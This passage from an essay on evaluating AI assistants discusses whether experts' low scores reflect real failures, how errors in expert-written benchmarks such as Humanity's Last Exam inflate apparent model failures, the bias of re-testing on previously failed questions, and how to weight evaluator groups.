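A kind of failure can be missing from the novices' list because it never came up in their conversations, or because it came up and they didn't recognise it. Only the first case would show that experts' questions elicit kinds of failure that novices' questions don't. In the exam experiment from *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, novices asked the assistant more questions than experts did but often failed to recognise its hallucinations, so they could easily have encountered more of them than the experts while reporting fewer.

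Experts also miss failures. Martin-Boyle and colleagues turned scientists' criticisms of a question-answering system into a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories. When ten other scientists used the list, it seemed to help them notice errors they had missed, especially subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. A novice with the same list might find some of these errors, though probably not those that require knowledge of the field.

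Jung and Na came close to testing this with people. After each task, they showed participants diaries of the same task from an expert, an intermediate and a novice AI agent. In 41% of responses, people said the AI had found issues they had missed, and in 19% they said they had found issues the AI had missed. But the agents' conversations differed from the participants', so a person may have "missed" an issue that never arose in their own. Jung and Na also don't report whether the expert's diary contained more of these issues than the novice's, which would have been the most useful result for the claim about experts.

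To separate the two explanations, experts could read the novices' conversations and mark every failure, using one shared list of categories. If they found a category that the novices hadn't reported, the novices had met that failure without noticing it. If a category appeared often in the experts' conversations but never in the novices', even with equal effort and expert readers for both, the experts' questions probably brought it out.

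Jung and Na could do a rough version of this without new conversations, because they already have 960 transcripts and a blind judge. They report only the judge's scores, but the judge could also mark the failures in every transcript using the same list of categories. They could then count the categories that appear only in the experts' conversations and those that appear only in the novices'.

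## What a low score from experts means

Experts may score a system lower because it failed them, but they can also see failures that aren't real. Jung and Na acknowledge that nobody has verified the issues their agents reported. They argue that an issue is more likely to be real when several agents report it. But one model played all the agents in each run, so if that model tends to misjudge a certain kind of answer, many agents could report the same false issue.

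### Mistakes in expert-written questions

Human experts' mistakes are easier to check in test sets than in conversations, because the experts write down the answers they consider correct. Several groups have checked *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test set by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025). According to the research organisation Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts competing for a $500,000 prize pool wrote its 2,500 questions. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) describes the low scores as intentional.

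Some of those low scores came from errors in the exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then did its own check. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Scale found an error rate of 18% in a health-focused subset. The rate rises to 25% under another way of counting experts' disagreements.

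Estimates for physics differ even more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, judged at least 86 of 202 questions (43%) defective. They also counted questions that were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption, which probably explains part of the difference.

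Some of the mistakes are simple. One question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which can never be negative, yet the official answer was −√2. The question's author used the right formula but made an arithmetic error at the end.

Ansari and colleagues looked only at the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in up to five attempts. They attributed 86 of these failures to defective questions or answers, four to the automatic marking and only eight to the model. After they removed the defective questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

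Removing questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not the questions are defective. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. If the model had earned nothing on the 86 removed questions, it would have scored about 82% on the other 116. The correction is therefore only as reliable as the auditors' judgement. They saw the model's answer and an AI-written review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two auditors reading the same exam question initially disagreed about the cause of the failure in 24 of 84 cases.

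The evidence from another test set, CMT-Benchmark, is less open to this objection because the auditors reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They found defects in 30 questions and repaired 29 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Experts had written this set too, so defective questions aren't limited to Humanity's Last Exam.

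*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong official answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose problem or answer was corrected. The reviewers also used models' answers as evidence when making repairs, so the corrections may be somewhat biased towards answers that models tend to give.

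One of their examples shows how specialist knowledge can lead an expert to a wrong answer. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. This does happen in practice, but the algorithm itself gives exactly 100%, the answer Zhai and colleagues adopted.

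### Why better systems face more false complaints

Keeping only the questions that models fail also concentrates the experts' mistakes. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and never gives the wrong official answer to the 50, it will appear to fail 240 questions, and 21% of those apparent failures will be the experts' mistakes. A better model that answers 95% of the 950 correctly will fail only about 48 of them but will still appear to fail the same 50, so the experts' mistakes will make up more than half of its apparent failures.

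FutureHouse blames this kind of incentive for the high error rate in Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The same thing can happen when a cardiologist tests a chatbot. As the chatbot improves, her mistaken complaints will make up a growing share of all her complaints, even if she makes no more of them than before. Her error rate may be much lower than the exam writers' because she wins no prize for making the model fail. But if she gives a strong system a low score, a second cardiologist should check the reported failures before anyone tries to fix them.

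### Questions kept because a model failed them

Even if every official answer is right, choosing questions that a model has failed will lower its score. Suppose that a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Its average accuracy is 75%. On one run, we expect it to fail 25 of the easier questions and 225 of the harder ones. If we keep these 250 failures and ask the same questions again, its expected accuracy is

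$$\frac{25\times0.95+225\times0.55}{250}=59\%.$$

The model and the difficulty of each question stay the same, but the score falls from 75% to 59% because harder questions make up 90% of the new set, compared with half of the original. An expert who saves the prompts a chatbot failed and later uses them to evaluate it will record a low score for the same reason.

Testing models on questions that one of them failed can also make that model look worse than an equally accurate one. Suppose a second model has a 75% chance of answering each of the 1,000 questions correctly, making it as accurate as the first on the full set. On the 250 questions that the first model failed, the second would be expected to score 75% and the first only 59%, so a leaderboard built from those questions would put the first model 16 points behind.

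In 2021, researchers debated test sets built from questions that models fail. Supporters wanted tests that would stay hard as models improved. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that selecting for failure guarantees that current models do badly, but not that the test measures the skill researchers care about. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Jason Phang and colleagues filtered existing test sets using 18 models. Filtering with stronger models left harder questions, but the ranking of the models being tested could change with the choice of filter. This filtering also favoured questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed about, much as the search for hard questions seems to have collected disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

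### Humanity's First Exam

Models can fail questions that require no expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in related groups of four, each built from an original "seed" question. A seed qualified only if a panel of five models, each trying it four times, gave at least one wrong answer.

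This filter is much weaker than the one in the 1,000-question example. Even if all five models had a 97% chance of answering a seed correctly on each try, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries would be about 46%. So it isn't surprising that the best five of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested score 96% to 98% on a single try. The average for these five fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models.

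Scores on this exam don't measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose seeds partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd coming from such a capable system. But the results show that a panel of experts working on problems from their own fields could miss weaknesses that anyone can expose, such as errors in counting mugs.

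Humanity's First Exam came with a public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Humanity's Last Exam used a similar incentive, but mistaken answers should be easier to catch in the new exam because checking them takes no special knowledge.

### Tasks from experts' own work

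A fairer picture of what experts ask for should start from their work, not from models' failures. *Xpertbench* (2026), by the research group ByteDance Seed, has 1,346 tasks that professionals based on their own jobs in fields such as finance, law, education and healthcare. In one, a credit analyst has to compare the finances of two defence companies. Other experts then kept only the tasks that were typical of each profession.

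Even so, the professionals were told to write tasks they thought models would usually fail, and the selection panel kept those that challenged current models. The results therefore probably understate how well a model would do on all of a professional's requests, though by less than if every task had to be one that a model had failed.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.2% on a subset of 245 tasks. Each task has a list of requirements, usually between 15 and 40, and the score is the share that the answer meets, weighted by importance. An answer could score 90% and still be useless if it missed an essential requirement, so 66.2% doesn't mean that the model completed two thirds of the tasks acceptably. The score also depends on a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received an expert's marking of another answer to the same task as a guide.

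### Whose experience an average describes

An average score describes a particular mixture of users. Take the network engineer and the student from the opening example, who gave the same assistant 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose that these are the averages for all experts and novices. If $p$ is the share of experts, the overall average is

$$M=0.6p+0.8(1-p).$$

A panel of half experts and half novices would give the assistant an average score of 0.70. If only 5% of its users are experts, the average across users is 0.79. If the share of experts rises to 25%, the average will fall to 0.75, even though the assistant has not become worse for anyone.

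A developer also has to decide whether to average scores over users or over conversations. If experts are 5% of users but have 20% of conversations, the average is 0.79 when each user counts equally and 0.76 when each conversation does. The second figure describes the assistant's work as a whole.

The mix of experts and novices matters little when the gap between their scores is small. With Jung and Na's averages of 0.807 for experts and 0.837 for novices, going from all novices to all experts would lower the overall score by only 0.03. When the gap is large, or the developer doesn't know how many users are experts, reporting the groups separately is better because readers can weight the scores to match their own users. For example, an average dominated by students would be of little use to a hospital buying a chatbot for its cardiologists.

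Separate scores are especially useful when different groups would favour different systems. In *Xpertbench*, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% on finance and 42.8% on engineering and applied science, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.3% and 49.6%. For a company whose requests are 80% finance and 20% engineering, the weighted averages are 76.3% for GPT-5.4 and 68.5% for Claude. With those shares reversed, they are 51.2% and 54.3%, so Claude comes out ahead. The lead changes hands when finance makes up about 37% of the requests. (Newer models have replaced both of these, and the samples are small, so the exact figure isn't a guide to what to buy.)

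If 95% of an assistant's users are novices, novices should supply about 95% of the requests, but experts should check the accuracy of the answers because novices may not notice errors. Survivors of technology-facilitated abuse, for example, were about as confident in following flawed advice as sound advice. Novices should judge whether they can understand and use the answers. This division also keeps experts' stricter standards on matters of taste from lowering the score for people who don't share them.

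### Choosing evaluators for a purpose

To estimate a system's ordinary quality, a developer should draw requests at random from real use or recruit evaluators in the same proportions as the users. Jung and Na instead had a coordinating model rank 32 agents by how well each one's expertise and personality suited the task, and a panel of four consisted of the top four. This may be a sensible way to find problems, but the resulting average describes a group of users unusually well matched to the task.

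Jung and Na recommend four agents for continuous monitoring, eight to twelve for periodic audits, and both agents and a study of human users before a major launch. For monitoring, an unrepresentative panel can work well if it stays the same, because the developer only needs to know whether the score has changed. Jung and Na also advise mixing levels of expertise, which they say makes scores steadier and uncovers more problems than a uniform panel. But they report no comparison of panels with different levels of expertise, and their 32 identical agents produced scores about as reliable as the mixed panel's.

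Ranking strong models calls for harder questions, and experts are usually the best people to write them. Suppose that two models answer 98% and 96% of ordinary requests correctly. We would need to test each model on about 1,100 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If they answer 70% and 50% of an expert's questions correctly, about 90 questions per model would be enough. The experts should write the questions without trying them on any of the models being ranked, so that the set isn't biased against one of them. Other experts should solve the questions before they see the official answers. The scores show which model does better on this kind of work, but they are weak evidence of how often either one fails an ordinary user.

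A developer looking for faults to repair needs broad coverage rather than a representative panel, so the panel should include experts from several fields, novices who write unclear requests, and people good at inventing odd puzzles like the one about the mugs. It makes sense for these testers to pursue weak answers and keep every prompt that causes a failure. The panel's average score is of little interest because it mostly reflects how hard the testers tried.

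The developer can misjudge a repair by testing it on those saved prompts. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model failed all 250 saved questions on the first run, but its expected score on them in the next run is 59%, even without any repair. A developer who changed something irrelevant in between might think the change had fixed more than half of the failures. The developer can avoid this by running the old and new versions several times each on the saved prompts, then testing both on new prompts of the same kind.
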